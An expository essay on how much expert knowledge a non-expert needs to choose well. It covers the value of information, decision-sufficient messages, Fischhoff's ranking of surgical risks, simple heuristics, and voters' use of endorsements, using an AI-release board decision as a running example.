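# How much of what an expert knows does a non-expert need in order to choose well?

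## What a decision needs from an expert

People and institutions often have to make choices that depend on knowledge they lack. A patient chooses between treatments without having studied medicine, and a parliament with few physicists among its members votes on nuclear power. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well when the outcome is uncertain, gives a way to work out how much of the relevant subject they need to know. At least in principle, the amount can be very small.

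Suppose a company has built a new AI system and its board must decide whether to release it. No director has any technical training. The company's safety engineers have tested the system for months and could talk for weeks about what they found. How much of that does the board need to hear?

The board is the *chooser*, the person or body that must decide but lacks the relevant expertise. The engineers are the *expert*, which can be a person or an AI system with knowledge the chooser lacks. The chooser's options are *acts*, and the board has two, release and hold. A *state* is one complete way the facts relevant to the choice could be. For now, there are two states, one in which the system is safe and one in which it is harmful. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the chooser's own values. Suppose that releasing has utility +10 if the system is safe and −50 if it is harmful,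 while holding has utility 0 either way. These numbers are arbitrary, but they mean that the directors consider a harmful release five times as bad as a safe one is good. Suppose also that, before hearing from the engineers, the directors put the chance of harm at 0.1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out the orthodox rule, which is to prefer the act with the greatest expected utility, where utility reflects the chooser's own values. To get an act's expected utility, the board multiplies the act's utility in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results. Releasing comes to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 and holding comes to 0, so a board that hears nothing from its engineers should release.

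The engineers' evidence can change that choice only by changing the 0.1 chance of harm. The board's probabilities after it considers the evidence are its *posterior*. If the posterior chance of harm is *p*, releasing has an expected utility of 10(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, or 10 − 60*p*. This is zero at *p* = 1/6, so the board should release if the risk is below one in six and hold if it is above. For this choice, the board needs to learn from months of test results only which side of one in six the risk is on.

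### What finding out is worth

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, gave a formula for the worth of evidence in 1966, in a short paper called "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal some uncertain quantity before the decision. The most that the offer is worth is the expected profit with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected profit without it. With utility in place of profit, and with any source of messages in place of the clairvoyant, the *value of information* is

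$$V = \mathbb{E}_m\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid m]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

where *a* is an act, *s* a state, *u* the utility and *m* the message that the chooser receives. To compute the left-hand term, the chooser goes through the possible messages one at a time, works out the posterior after each, notes the expected utility of the best act given that posterior, and averages over the messages by how likely each one is. The right-hand term is what the chooser can expect from acting at once.

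A clairvoyant who told the board whether the system is harmful would raise its expected utility to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is 5 more than the 4 it expects from releasing the system without knowing. Howard pointed out that no study of an uncertain quantity can be worth more than knowing the quantity outright, so a testing programme that costs the company more than 5 is not worth buying, however good the testers are.

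Real reports fall short of clairvoyance. Suppose the engineers' next report will move the board's estimate of the risk to either 0.05 or 0.15, with equal chances. (The two must average to the board's current estimate of 0.1, because a board that expected a report to raise its estimate on average should have raised it already.) Most engineers would call a finding that halves the estimate or raises it by half substantial, but this report is worth nothing to the board because the board will release either way. Releasing has an expected utility of 7 at a risk of 0.05 and 1 at a risk of 0.15, which average to the 4 that the board had before the report.

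Suppose instead that the report has a 1/4 chance of moving the board's estimate of the risk to 0.30 and a 3/4 chance of moving it to about 0.033 (one in thirty). Weighted by their chances, these estimates also average 0.1. At 0.30, releasing would have an expected utility of −8, so the board holds and gets 0. At one in thirty, it releases and expects 8. Its expected utility with the report is therefore 3/4 × 8 = 6, and the report is worth 2.

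A report has value when it moves the risk across one-sixth, and its value grows with the distance past that line. A finding that takes the risk from 0.16 to 0.17 changes the best act, but a board that never hears of it loses almost nothing, because at 0.17 releasing is only 0.2 worse than holding. Missing a finding that takes the risk to 0.30 would be a much greater loss, because releasing is then much worse than holding.

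This notion of information differs from the one engineers had borrowed from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, and Howard wrote partly to separate the two. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities. If losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally improbable, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense, though only one matters much to the person who hears it.

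Howard's own example illustrates the same point about the facts within a single decision. A company is bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost it, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost beforehand would add only 1/96, so even a thorough briefing on costs from an accountant would barely help the directors choose a bid. Learning the rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the expected profit. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the two values added together. Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, though its range is only twice as wide, because a company that knows the rival bid can decide for itself whether it wins.

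The value of information also depends on what the chooser already believes. *Value of Science 203* (Kuwayama and Aldy, 2022) retells an example about a farmer with a crop worth $50,000. She can harvest all of it today for $10,000, or spread the work over today and tomorrow for $5,000 and risk heavy rain tomorrow. A perfect forecast is worth most to her, about $3,900, when she puts the chance of rain at two in nine, because the two plans then look equally good to her. A farmer who is certain about the weather should pay nothing for a forecast, even if she is wrong.

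The board example shows the same pattern. Perfect information is worth most, about 8.3, to directors who initially put the risk at one-sixth. Directors who put it at 0.01 would value the information at only 0.5. But if the engineers put the risk at 0.4, they will think those same directors are about to make a choice with an expected utility of −14. So how much people value advice is not a reliable sign of how much they need it, and those who would gain most from a short message may be the least inclined to ask for one.

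### How short the message can be

The value of information measures how much a message helps the chooser, which is a separate matter from how much the expert can leave out before the chooser does worse. A message is *decision-sufficient* if the chooser does as well with it as with everything the expert knows.

Suppose the system's safety depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write working malware and whether its safeguards survive a determined attack. These facts can combine in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways, and each combination is a state. The engineers know all ten facts and the board's utilities, so they can sort the states into those where releasing is best and those where holding is best. They can then tell the board which group the actual state belongs to with one bit, "release" or "hold".

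Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, proves that this sorting is the coarsest one that works. The expert can merge states that call for the same act without losing anything the board needs, but must keep apart states that call for different acts. Otherwise the board would hear the same message in two such states, act the same way in both, and be wrong in one of them. Walsh presents the result as a version of a familiar idea in decision theory rather than a new theorem. That seems right, because economists have discussed describing states by their relevance to the payoff since at least Marschak (1963), in *The Payoff-Relevant Description of States and Acts*.

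The length of the message thus depends on the number of acts, not the number of facts. Thirty yes-or-no facts make more than a billion states, but the board still needs only one bit to choose between two acts. With four acts, it would need two. The expert has just as much work to do, because somebody has to know the ten facts and how they combine to find out which pile the state is in.

Experts are usually unsure of the state too, so the sorting applies to their posteriors. If the engineers can say at best that the risk is 0.30 or that it is one in thirty, the board needs only the word "hold" or "release" from them. The board will still sometimes be wrong, because one release in thirty will turn out harmful. A decision-sufficient message lets the chooser decide as well as the expert would, which is worth 2 here, while the clairvoyant's advice would be worth 5.

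When a message falls short of that standard, the utility lost by choosing on the message instead of on the expert's full knowledge is the *regret*. Walsh gives the regret that comes from merging a group of states *C* under one message:

$$\text{regret}(C) = \sum_{s \in C} P(s)\max_a u(a,s) \;-\; \max_a \sum_{s \in C} P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

A group's regret is what the chooser would get by choosing the best act for each state in the group, minus what it gets from the best single act for the whole group. If an expert knows whether the system is harmful but tells the board nothing, both states are in one group, and the regret is 9 − 4 = 5, which is again the value of perfect information. An expert may also merge states that have different best acts, as long as the total regret stays below whatever the chooser can tolerate.

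Walsh gives a small example in which a confidence score, a popular kind of short message, is not enough to choose well. The chooser can go ahead, check further, or abstain. In two situations the expert is 90 per cent confident of the same conclusion, but in one the evidence comes from a sound source and in the other from a fragile one. Going ahead is worth 0.50 with the sound source and −0.10 with the fragile one, while checking is worth 0.35 in both. The best choice is therefore to go ahead with the sound source and check with the fragile one, but the score is the same for both. If the two situations are equally common, a chooser who sees only the score should always check, and loses 0.075 on average compared with one who also knows the source.

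If the board can only release or hold, "We are 90 per cent sure that it is safe" is enough for it to choose. If it can also order another week of tests, it needs to know whether that week would settle anything, which the board cannot work out from the 90 per cent figure.

### What the short message takes for granted

The one-bit result is correct, but it depends on several assumptions that often don't hold for real choosers and experts, so it doesn't show that boards need only one bit from their engineers.

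The expert must know the chooser's values. The engineers need the +10 and the −50 before they can sort anything. A board that rated a harmful release at −150 would switch at a risk of 1/16, so the same findings could lead to the opposite recommendation.

The list of acts must also stay fixed, but people think of new options in meetings. Suppose a director, on hearing "hold", proposes releasing the system to a handful of customers first, which has utility +4 if the system is safe and −5 if it is harmful. At a risk of 0.30, the limited release has an expected utility of 1.3 and is better than holding. At a risk of 0.60, its expected utility is −1.4 and holding is better. The engineers would have sent the word "hold" in both cases, so the board cannot tell from that word which case it is in. A message that is sufficient for one list of acts can be useless for a slightly longer one.

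The chooser also needs the expert to be honest. Howard noted that a clairvoyant may be imperfect because of "incompetence or mendacity or both", and his method can account for both if the chooser knows how often they occur. But an expert can also mislead without lying. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can raise the rate at which a perfectly rational judge convicts by his choice of arguments and evidence. So besides avoiding false statements, the engineers have to sort the states by what is best for the board rather than for themselves.

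The chooser must also believe the message. Suppose the directors think the engineers are right 60 per cent of the time, whether the system is safe or harmful. On hearing "hold", they should raise the risk from 1/10 to 1/7. That is still below one-sixth, so they release anyway. The message is worth nothing to them, even if the engineers are in fact never wrong.

The chooser must also understand what it has heard, including where it came from. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out that the value of information can never be negative for someone who uses it well, because such a person can always ignore it. They then show that this guarantee fails for people who treat advice as independent of what they already know when both rest on the same evidence. The doubtful board, for example, has heard "hold", correctly put the risk at 1/7,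 and is about to release. An outside auditor, who has only read the engineers' conclusion, now also tells it to hold. If the directors count this as fresh evidence of the same strength, they will put the risk at 1/5 and hold, giving up a choice worth about 1.4. Amin and colleagues recommend measuring the marginal value of advice, which is its value on top of what the chooser already has. The marginal value of the auditor's advice is zero even for a perfectly rational board.

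This also assumes that the chooser has no relevant information of its own. Suppose a director has received a customer's complaint that is three times as likely if the system is harmful as if it is safe, and that the engineers have not seen it and did not test for anything like it. The engineers recommend release. If they had put the risk of harm at one in thirty, the complaint raises it to 0.09 and the board should still release. If they had put it at 0.15, the complaint raises it to 0.35 and the board should hold. Their recommendation is the same in both cases, but a probability would have let the director work out which decision was right.

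Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) prove in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* that a loss of this kind can persist however long the two sides talk. In their model, two agents each see some of a series of coin flips, which together determine how likely each of two acts is to be correct. The agents take turns sending messages. If they send only the act they currently favour, every message repeats what the first flip revealed. Sending a probability instead adds a flip's information with each message, and the last sender reaches the same estimate as someone who saw all the flips. In their example with three flips, agents who exchange only acts settle on the inferior act a quarter of the time.

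This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that claims to which an agent assigns a 70 per cent probability turn out true about 70 per cent of the time. When Shi and colleagues had language models solve a maze together, the models' stated probabilities were often no more useful than bare proposals until the researchers corrected them. So a longer message helps a chooser who has private information, provided that the expert's probabilities are calibrated.

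Four views about how far experts can shorten what they know differ over these assumptions. People who think a few facts settle most choices trust the chooser to understand those facts and apply its own values to them, and they expect that few facts can shift the chooser's probabilities enough to change the best choice. Others think a recommendation or an endorsement is enough, because a chooser can often judge whether an expert is honest and shares its values without following the expert's reasons. Those who think a summary must fit the chooser's values doubt that experts know those values well enough to sort the states for somebody else. Those who think some expertise cannot be shortened deny that the expert can always fix the acts and states in advance, or put the result in a form the chooser can understand, especially where facts matter only in combination.

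## The view that a few facts settle most choices

Some decision analysts hold that most of what experts know would not change anyone's choice, and that passing it on distracts people from the facts that would. Baruch Fischhoff, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has developed this view in detail, partly with the lawyer Jon Merz.

In *Need to Know*, Fischhoff (2000) notes that doctors, manufacturers and the operators of hazardous plants often have a duty to inform people. He thinks they should tell their audience what it most needs to know and stop once it knows enough to decide. Handing over every fact anyone could conceivably want is the simplest way to meet the duty, but Fischhoff thinks such a "core dump" may be little better than silence, because people have limited time and cannot easily pick out the facts that matter.

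This view does not come from a low opinion of the public. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Fischhoff argues that experts sometimes hold back because they overestimate how much they would have to explain. Nobody needs a course in ecology to understand that scientists have little experience with the effects of ocean acidification, and that may be what a minister most needs to hear from them. Detlof von Winterfeldt (2013) makes a similar argument in *Bridging the gap between science and decision making*. He says that every decision rests on beliefs and values, and that the job of science is to improve the beliefs, but that scientists often don't understand what information decision-makers need.

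A fact is *decision-relevant* if, alone or together with others, it could change which act is best for the chooser. The definition of the value of information implies that some facts fail this test. The analysts add two empirical claims. They think that decision-relevant facts are usually few, and that an analyst can find them in advance for thousands of people with different bodies and values, without questioning each person.

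### How the analysts find the facts

Fischhoff advises scientists to begin by letting the people who have to choose talk about the decisions they face, until the scientists can paraphrase what they heard and be told, "Yes, you understand us."

The analyst then builds a model of the decision that includes the possible acts, the outcomes people care about, and the factors that affect how likely each outcome is. Morgan and Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, recommend drawing the model as an influence diagram, in which each factor is a node and an arrow joins two nodes if knowing one should change a prediction of the other. For example, an arrow would run from age to severe COVID-19.

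A leaflet has many readers, and one set of utilities can't represent them all. The analyst therefore simulates a population whose members differ in their circumstances and values, and works out each member's best choice with and without a given fact. The analyst then ranks the facts by how many members' best choices they change, with the highest first.

The next step is to find out what people already believe, through open-ended interviews. Radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, is easy to get rid of, but when researchers interviewed people about it, they found that people thought it was a lasting contaminant, like the waste at a toxic dump. A homeowner who believes this has little reason to pay for a radon test, because he thinks he could do nothing about a bad result. Telling him that the problem can be fixed may improve his choice more than any further detail about the gas.

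The expert then tells people only the critical facts that they are missing or, as *Accentuate the Relevant* adds, that are available to them but not understood. Morgan and Fischhoff would have the expert test each draft by asking readers to say aloud whatever comes to mind as they read, and then revise it. Fischhoff's last step is to check whether people still misunderstand more than the law and ethics of the situation allow.

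What belongs in a message can also depend on how closely people will follow it. Donna Riley, in doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon, modelled how much methylene chloride, a solvent linked to cancer, people inhale when they use paint stripper. In a small workroom, opening the windows fully reduced exposure as much as taking every recommended break. But partly opened windows worked much better than occasional breaks, so a label for people who follow instructions loosely should stress ventilation.

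The same work compared the labels of six products from a hardware store. Product B's label was by far the best for users who read and followed only the first five items, but product A's was best for users who read everything, and left them with virtually no exposure. Most users probably read much less than the whole label. In an experiment with a chemical cleaner, fewer than 5 per cent of people looked at the precautions on the back label, though 18 per cent later said they had read the label and 76 per cent said they normally read labels. Product A's label included the right facts, but in places where few people would read them.

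### Thirteen risks of one operation

The analysts carried out the ranking in full for a problem in medical law. A patient who suffers a complication that his doctor failed to warn him about may have a claim even if nobody treated him carelessly. According to *An Empirical Analysis of the Medical Informed Consent Doctrine* (Merz 1991), such a patient in most American states had to prove that the doctor had a duty to disclose the risk and did not, that the patient would have refused the procedure if he had known, and that the procedure caused him an injury that money could compensate. Courts decided whether he would have refused by asking what a reasonable patient would have done. So the law already treated a fact as important partly because it would have changed the choice.

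States disagreed about which risks a doctor had to mention. At the time, a slim majority used a professional standard, which required doctors to disclose what their peers would. Fischhoff points out that this can entrench bad practice. Most of the others required doctors to disclose whatever was "material" to the patient's decision. Louisiana listed risks by statute, including death, brain damage, paralysis and disfiguring scars. Oregon had doctors describe the procedure in general terms, say that there might be risks and alternatives, and then ask whether the patient wanted to hear more. Merz concluded from the court cases that it was hard to tell what doctors had to disclose from what they didn't.

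In 1993, Merz, Fischhoff and two colleagues proposed using calculation to decide which facts are material to a choice. Their example was carotid endarterectomy, in which a surgeon scrapes out a clogged artery leading to the brain to reduce the risk of stroke. Fischhoff's account of the analysis lists 13 serious things that can go wrong with the operation.

The analysts used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws values at random from chosen probability distributions, to create a population of imaginary patients. One set of distributions described how patients' bodies might respond to surgery, and another described how much patients would value or dislike each result. Every imaginary patient would benefit from the operation if it had no risks and cost nothing. The analysts then added the probability of a complication, estimated from medical research, and checked whether the operation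 was still worth having.

In the simplest version, a patient gets benefit *B* from the operation and would lose *L* from a complication that has probability *p*. Learning of the complication should make the patient decline if *pL* is greater than *B*, so

$$\text{share swayed} = \Pr(pL > B)$$

where the probability is taken over the patients in the simulated population. Suppose that death has a loss of 100 and a probability of 2 per cent. The risk then costs 2, so a patient who puts the benefit at 3 should go ahead and one who puts it at 1 should decline. (These numbers are only for illustration.) A rare and mild complication changes the answer only for patients who were close to declining anyway.

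About 15 per cent of the simulated patients should have declined the operation on learning its risk of death. The risk of a stroke or other neurological damage would sway 5 per cent, and the risk of facial paralysis 3 per cent. The figure is 1.1 per cent for a heart attack, 0.9 for lung damage and 0.8 for headache. Each of the other seven risks would sway less than half a per cent, and four of them, including broken teeth and kidney trouble, would sway about one patient in ten thousand. If these shares can be added together, the three largest make up 23 of about 26.5 percentage points, and nearly three-quarters of the patients should have the operation whatever they hear about its risks.

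It isn't certain that these percentages can be added together. Fischhoff writes that "another" 5 per cent should decline on hearing about stroke, which suggests a running total, but his table gives the share who would decline on learning of each risk. If the analysts tested each risk separately, they could have missed patients who should decline only because of the combined risks. Suppose a patient rates the benefit at 10, the risk of death at minus 6 and the risk of stroke at minus 5. Neither risk alone outweighs the benefit, but together they do, so the patient should decline. With separate tests, both facts would look useless for this patient.

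Counting the choices a fact would change also doesn't measure how much those changes matter. Suppose one fact would change the choice of 5 per cent of patients, each of whom would otherwise lose 1 unit of utility. Leaving it out loses an average of 0.05 units per patient. If another fact would change the choice of only 1 per cent, but each would otherwise lose 20 units, the average loss is 0.20. Omitting the second fact therefore causes more regret, even though it would change fewer choices. Fischhoff's general method ranks facts by their effect on expected utility, which is the better measure, and he calls the risk that would make the most patients decline only "arguably" the most important.

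These are problems with the ranking, and I doubt that fixing them would move broken teeth to the top.

The larger limit is that the patients were imaginary and chose perfectly, while real patients have to understand what they hear. Fischhoff expected death and stroke to need little explanation, since candidates for this operation already face both, so a doctor with a few minutes might best spend them describing what facial paralysis is like. That may have been optimistic, because Lloyd, Hayes and colleagues (2001) surveyed 71 patients on the waiting list for the same operation and found that most did not understand its risks and benefits.

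### When to act, what to pick and what else is possible

How many facts are enough also depends on the kind of decision. *Communicating scientific uncertainty* (Fischhoff and Davis, 2014) distinguishes decisions about when to act, choices among fixed options, and decisions in which people are still working out what their options are.

A family that has already planned its evacuation needs to know only whether the hurricane is dangerous enough to leave. A single probability can settle a choice like this if the expert states it as a number and defines the event precisely. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, once asked colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". Their answers ran from 1:4 to 4:1, or 20 to 80 per cent, so two leaders who read the same forecast could reasonably have made opposite choices.

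Fischhoff and colleagues found a similar problem in October 2005, when they surveyed experts about avian flu. Public health experts generally put the chance that the virus would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years at around 10 per cent, though a minority put it higher. Technology experts who were due to attend the same meeting gave higher figures. Fischhoff suspects that they had noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. But a 10 per cent chance was reason enough to worry about a disease that might kill 15 per cent of those infected. The 10 per cent figure was easy to understand, but Fischhoff could not find it anywhere in the extensive news coverage.

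A patient choosing between treatments needs to know the chances of the outcomes he cares about under each option, and to have some idea of how far to trust the evidence. Fischhoff and Davis give an example from trials of energy-saving programmes. Households cut their electricity use by 2.7 per cent in a month when they received weekly postcards telling them they were in a study. That was as much as the savings attributed to actual programmes in other trials. An official choosing among such programmes needs to know about the postcards, because they cast doubt on the figures for every option.

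Fischhoff and Davis also note that some choices are robust to uncertainty while others are sensitive to details. Choices of an amount are often robust, because the curve of expected utility is nearly flat around its highest point. In Howard's bidding example from the previous section, a bid that misses the best one by *d* loses *d*²/2, so bidding 1.35 instead of 1.25 loses only 0.005, or less than 2 per cent of the expected profit. A yes-or-no choice does not have this tolerance for error when the stakes are high and the facts could lie well to either side of the point where the better choice changes.

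The few-facts view is weakest for people who are still creating their options, because they need to know how things work. An analyst cannot rank facts by which option they favour before anyone has thought of the options. Fischhoff's own work on drinking water shows the difficulty. *Cryptosporidium* is a parasite that survives most water treatment, and one outbreak in Milwaukee sickened some 400,000 people. When Fischhoff and colleagues set out to improve the notices that tell people to boil their water, they found misunderstandings such as the belief that running the tap for a couple of hours would clear the parasite.

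When the analysts ran their model of an outbreak, however, they found that tests for the parasite took so long that the outbreak would probably have peaked or passed before anyone identified its source. Even a perfect notice that everybody obeyed would have failed to protect the most vulnerable people. Routine supplies of bottled water would have served them better, and the money for notices might have done more good if spent on faster tests. The analysts reached these options by combining microbiology, engineering, ecology and psychology. They could then explain the result in two sentences, but nobody could have reached it from a list of facts about boiling water.

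### Rules with few inputs

Research on simple decision rules gives the view some independent support, because extra facts can make predictions worse even when they are true and take no effort to get. Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton explain how this happens in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009). One of their examples is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person checks the most reliable clue first, such as whether each city has a team in the top football league. If only one does, the person picks that city and ignores everything else. If both or neither do, the person moves to the next clue.

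*How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1999) compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 prediction problems. Regression did better on the data used to fit it, with 77 per cent correct against 75. On new cases, take-the-best did better, with 71 per cent correct against 68, though it looked up only 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7.

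Gigerenzer and Brighton explain such results by splitting a method's expected error into parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the error that remains because a method has the wrong form, such as one that leaves out something that matters. Variance is the error from fitting the method to one limited sample, when another sample would have given different weights. Noise is whatever no method could predict. Suppose that a minor factor, measured on a standard scale and unrelated to the others, has a true weight of 0.2. Leaving it out adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the expected squared error. If the sample is so small that the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.3, including the factor adds 0.3², or 0.09, so the analyst predicts better without it. With four times as much data, the standard error falls to 0.15 and including the factor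 adds only 0.0225, so the analyst should include it.

In *Simple rules for complex decisions*, Jongbin Jung and colleagues (2017) developed a method for making such rules, called select, regress and round. The analyst selects a handful of the most predictive factors, runs a regression on those alone, and rounds the weights to small whole numbers that a person can add up mentally. They tested the method on more than 100,000 decisions by judges about whether to release defendants before trial. Their rule used only the defendant's age and record of missed court dates, and it performed about as well as a random forest (a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees) trained on all the available information.

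Jung and colleagues estimated that judges who followed the rule could have detained about half as many defendants with little change in the number who failed to appear. They had to estimate this because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court. They also tested the method on 22 data sets from different fields, and the simple rules again performed nearly as well as the complex models.

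These results support the few-facts view less than they seem to. A judge who uses the rule needs two facts about the defendant, but the researchers needed a very large file of past cases to learn which two, and how to weigh them. The judge could not have picked them out by looking at the defendant's papers. With a short rule, a chooser may therefore need to know little at the moment of choice, but still depends on someone else to have worked out the rule.

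The reasons for leaving facts out also differ. Fischhoff drops a surgical risk because knowing it would hardly change anyone's choice. Gigerenzer and Brighton would drop a factor that matters if nobody has enough data to weigh it well, and more data could justify including it. Both arguments favour short messages, but the statistical one applies best to predictions that people make repeatedly and can check against results. It applies less well to a board deciding whether to release a new kind of AI system, because the board doesn't have 100,000 earlier releases to learn from.

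### Who decides what goes into the model

All of this depends on the analyst having the right model. If the model omits an outcome that people care about, or an option they have, the ranking can be wrong even if it is precise. The carotid analysis compared having the operation with declining it. A patient who could take a drug instead would need facts about the drug, which are not among the 13 risks.

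An article in Scientific American describes researchers who made a mistake of this kind when they studied attitudes to nuclear power. They asked people to estimate the average number of deaths a year and were puzzled when strong opponents of nuclear power gave very low estimates. When they asked what risk meant to the opponents, they learned that the opponents were thinking of widespread catastrophe. Experts agreed with the opponents about the deaths in a typical year but saw less potential for disaster. A leaflet on annual deaths would have repeated what the opponents already believed without addressing this disagreement.

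The analysts reply that this is why they consult the audience before choosing facts and again before writing. Morgan and Fischhoff describe a study in Kenya of why farmers would not use a chemical dip that disinfects poultry carcasses and could reduce foodborne illness. The experts had not known that consumers avoided disinfected carcasses because they feared the chemicals. In Morgan and Fischhoff's method, the team adds a discovery like that to the experts' model and, if no member knows enough about it, brings in a scientist who does. Fischhoff likewise tells analysts to amend the model if interviews reveal a consequence they had neglected.

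This answer works well for missing concerns, since people can usually say what they are afraid of, but less well for missing options. Someone who has never heard of a treatment will not ask about it in an interview, and residents asked about boiling water would have been unlikely to propose a faster test for the parasite. Running the model did identify that option. Both checks will miss options and outcomes that neither the experts nor the audience has imagined, and there may be many of these in a new field.

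Experts can also lose some trust by selecting which facts to give. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, drawing partly on Fischhoff's work, notes that people reject facts they believe someone has filtered to manipulate them, and that leaving out facts they want to know weakens the rest of the message. Fischhoff accepts that access to all the information may be an important legal right even if people rarely use it. Oregon's rule for doctors partly provides this access, because the patient hears a short version and can then ask for the rest.

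Fischhoff also concedes that analyses like his are not the norm, because they need an unusual mix of disciplines and evidence. A patient reading a leaflet that names three risks cannot tell whether its author ranked thirteen risks and kept the top three or listed the first three that came to mind.

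## The view that a recommendation or an endorsement is enough

A patient who cannot tell whether a leaflet names the right risks could instead ask his doctor which option she would choose in his place. Some political scientists and philosophers think that choosers can often do without any facts about the subject if they have a reliable sign of what a well-informed person with similar values would choose. A recommendation can be such a sign, and so can an endorsement, in which a person or group publicly backs one side. The board needed only one bit from the engineers to choose between releasing and holding. Those who hold this view also claim that choosers can usually find someone to send the right bit, and can judge whether to believe it without following the reasons behind it.

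Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, two political scientists, developed this view for elections, where people vote on many subjects they have never studied. Newswise (1998) quotes them as saying that reasoned choice requires "the ability to predict the consequences of actions", not full information. A voter who cares about wildlife and learns that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, opposes a measure can predict something about its consequences without reading it. If she thinks tobacco companies want the opposite of what she wants, their support for a measure is also a reason to vote against it.

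### Five insurance measures in California

In November 1988, Californians voted on five measures to reform insurance. The Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103* reported that two came from the insurance industry, one from a dissident insurer, and one from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, while trial lawyers backed the fifth. The industry's $60 million campaign was the most expensive in the state's history. Neither major party had backed any of the measures, so voters could not follow their party.

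Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters who had faced these choices. He asked them which measures would bring in each of four policies, such as no-fault insurance or discounts for good drivers, and whether they knew the insurance industry's position. He then compared three groups: voters who did well on the policy questions and knew the industry's position, voters who did badly but knew the position, and voters who did badly and did not know it. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the second and third groups' votes were from the first group's.

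| Measure | Knew only the industry's position | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (trial lawyers) | 0.5 | 27.8 |
| 101 (dissident insurer) | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 103 (Nader) | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| 104 (industry) | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| 106 (industry) | 2.0 | 34.8 |

Poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted almost exactly as well-informed voters did. They mostly treated the industry as an opponent and voted against its position.

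Lupia's scoring exaggerated the match, because it gave voters credit for every wrong answer they left unticked. Someone who ticked one answer per question at random had a better than even chance of counting as well informed. If blanks score nothing and each wrong tick loses a point, the gaps grow to between 3 and 8 points for voters who knew only the industry's position, and to between 11 and 36 for voters who were neither well informed nor aware of that position. Knowing the industry's position still looks very useful, but not like a complete substitute for being well informed.

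The policy questions also required little knowledge. A voter could know which measure limited lawyers' fees without knowing whether that would lower his premiums. Voters who did well on the questions but did not know the industry's position voted less like the fully informed group than did voters who knew only that position. So the study may have compared a very useful fact with some less useful ones.

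Also, voting like well-informed people is a good sign only if they vote for what they want. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins tested this in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* using Proposition 7, a 2008 California measure that would have required utilities to get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. They interviewed 1,002 people leaving 13 polling places in San Diego. Early in each interview, they asked whether the voter favoured a substantial increase in renewable power even if it raised electricity rates. Later they asked how the person had voted, whether they knew two facts about the measure, and whether they knew that the gas and electric companies opposed it.

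As in 1988, voters who knew the companies' position voted much like voters who knew the facts. But neither group voted in line with their stated preferences more often than people who knew nothing. About 36 per cent of those who favoured renewable power voted against the measure, while only 12.5 per cent of those who did not favour renewable power voted for the measure. Burnett and colleagues think many people vote no as a defence when a measure is complicated.

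This seriously challenges the inference from 1988, though one survey question is a crude way to find out what somebody wants. The measure set no limit on rises in electricity bills, so a person who wanted more renewable power could still think it a bad law. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. Better-educated and more politically knowledgeable voters were also more likely to vote no, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been good decisions.

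### When the available cues are poor

Larry Bartels, a political scientist then at Princeton, asked whether uninformed voters choose well with whatever cues they have. His 1996 study, "Uninformed Votes", covered the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He describes the method in *The Irrational Electorate*. He used survey data to estimate how information changed the votes of people with similar social and demographic characteristics, then worked out how each voter would probably have chosen if fully informed.

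The voters' actual choices were about halfway between those estimates and the results of tossing a coin. Some of the errors cancelled out, but the popular vote still differed from the fully informed result by an average of three percentage points, enough to reverse a close election. Incumbents did better than they would have with an informed electorate. Errors cancel only if they are independent, which they are not when millions of people see the same misleading advertisement.

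Bartels complains that enthusiasts for cues seldom check whether the cues are reliable. In 1976, President Gerald Ford tried to eat a tamale in Texas without taking off the corn husk. The political scientist Samuel Popkin argued that this gave Mexican-American voters good reason to doubt that Ford understood their concerns. Bartels replies that nobody knows whether Ford cared less about those voters than his rival, Ronald Reagan, did.

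In *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making* (2001), Lau and Redlawsk studied how people used cues in mock presidential campaigns run on a computer. Participants could open items about the candidates but did not have time to read everything, and the computer recorded what they opened. The researchers checked whether participants relied on five cues: party, ideology, endorsements, opinion polls and the candidates' appearance. They counted a vote as correct if it went to the candidate closest to the participant's own political views, which they had asked about beforehand. According to Science News' *Simpleminded Voters*, nearly all of the 657 participants used such shortcuts at least some of the time.

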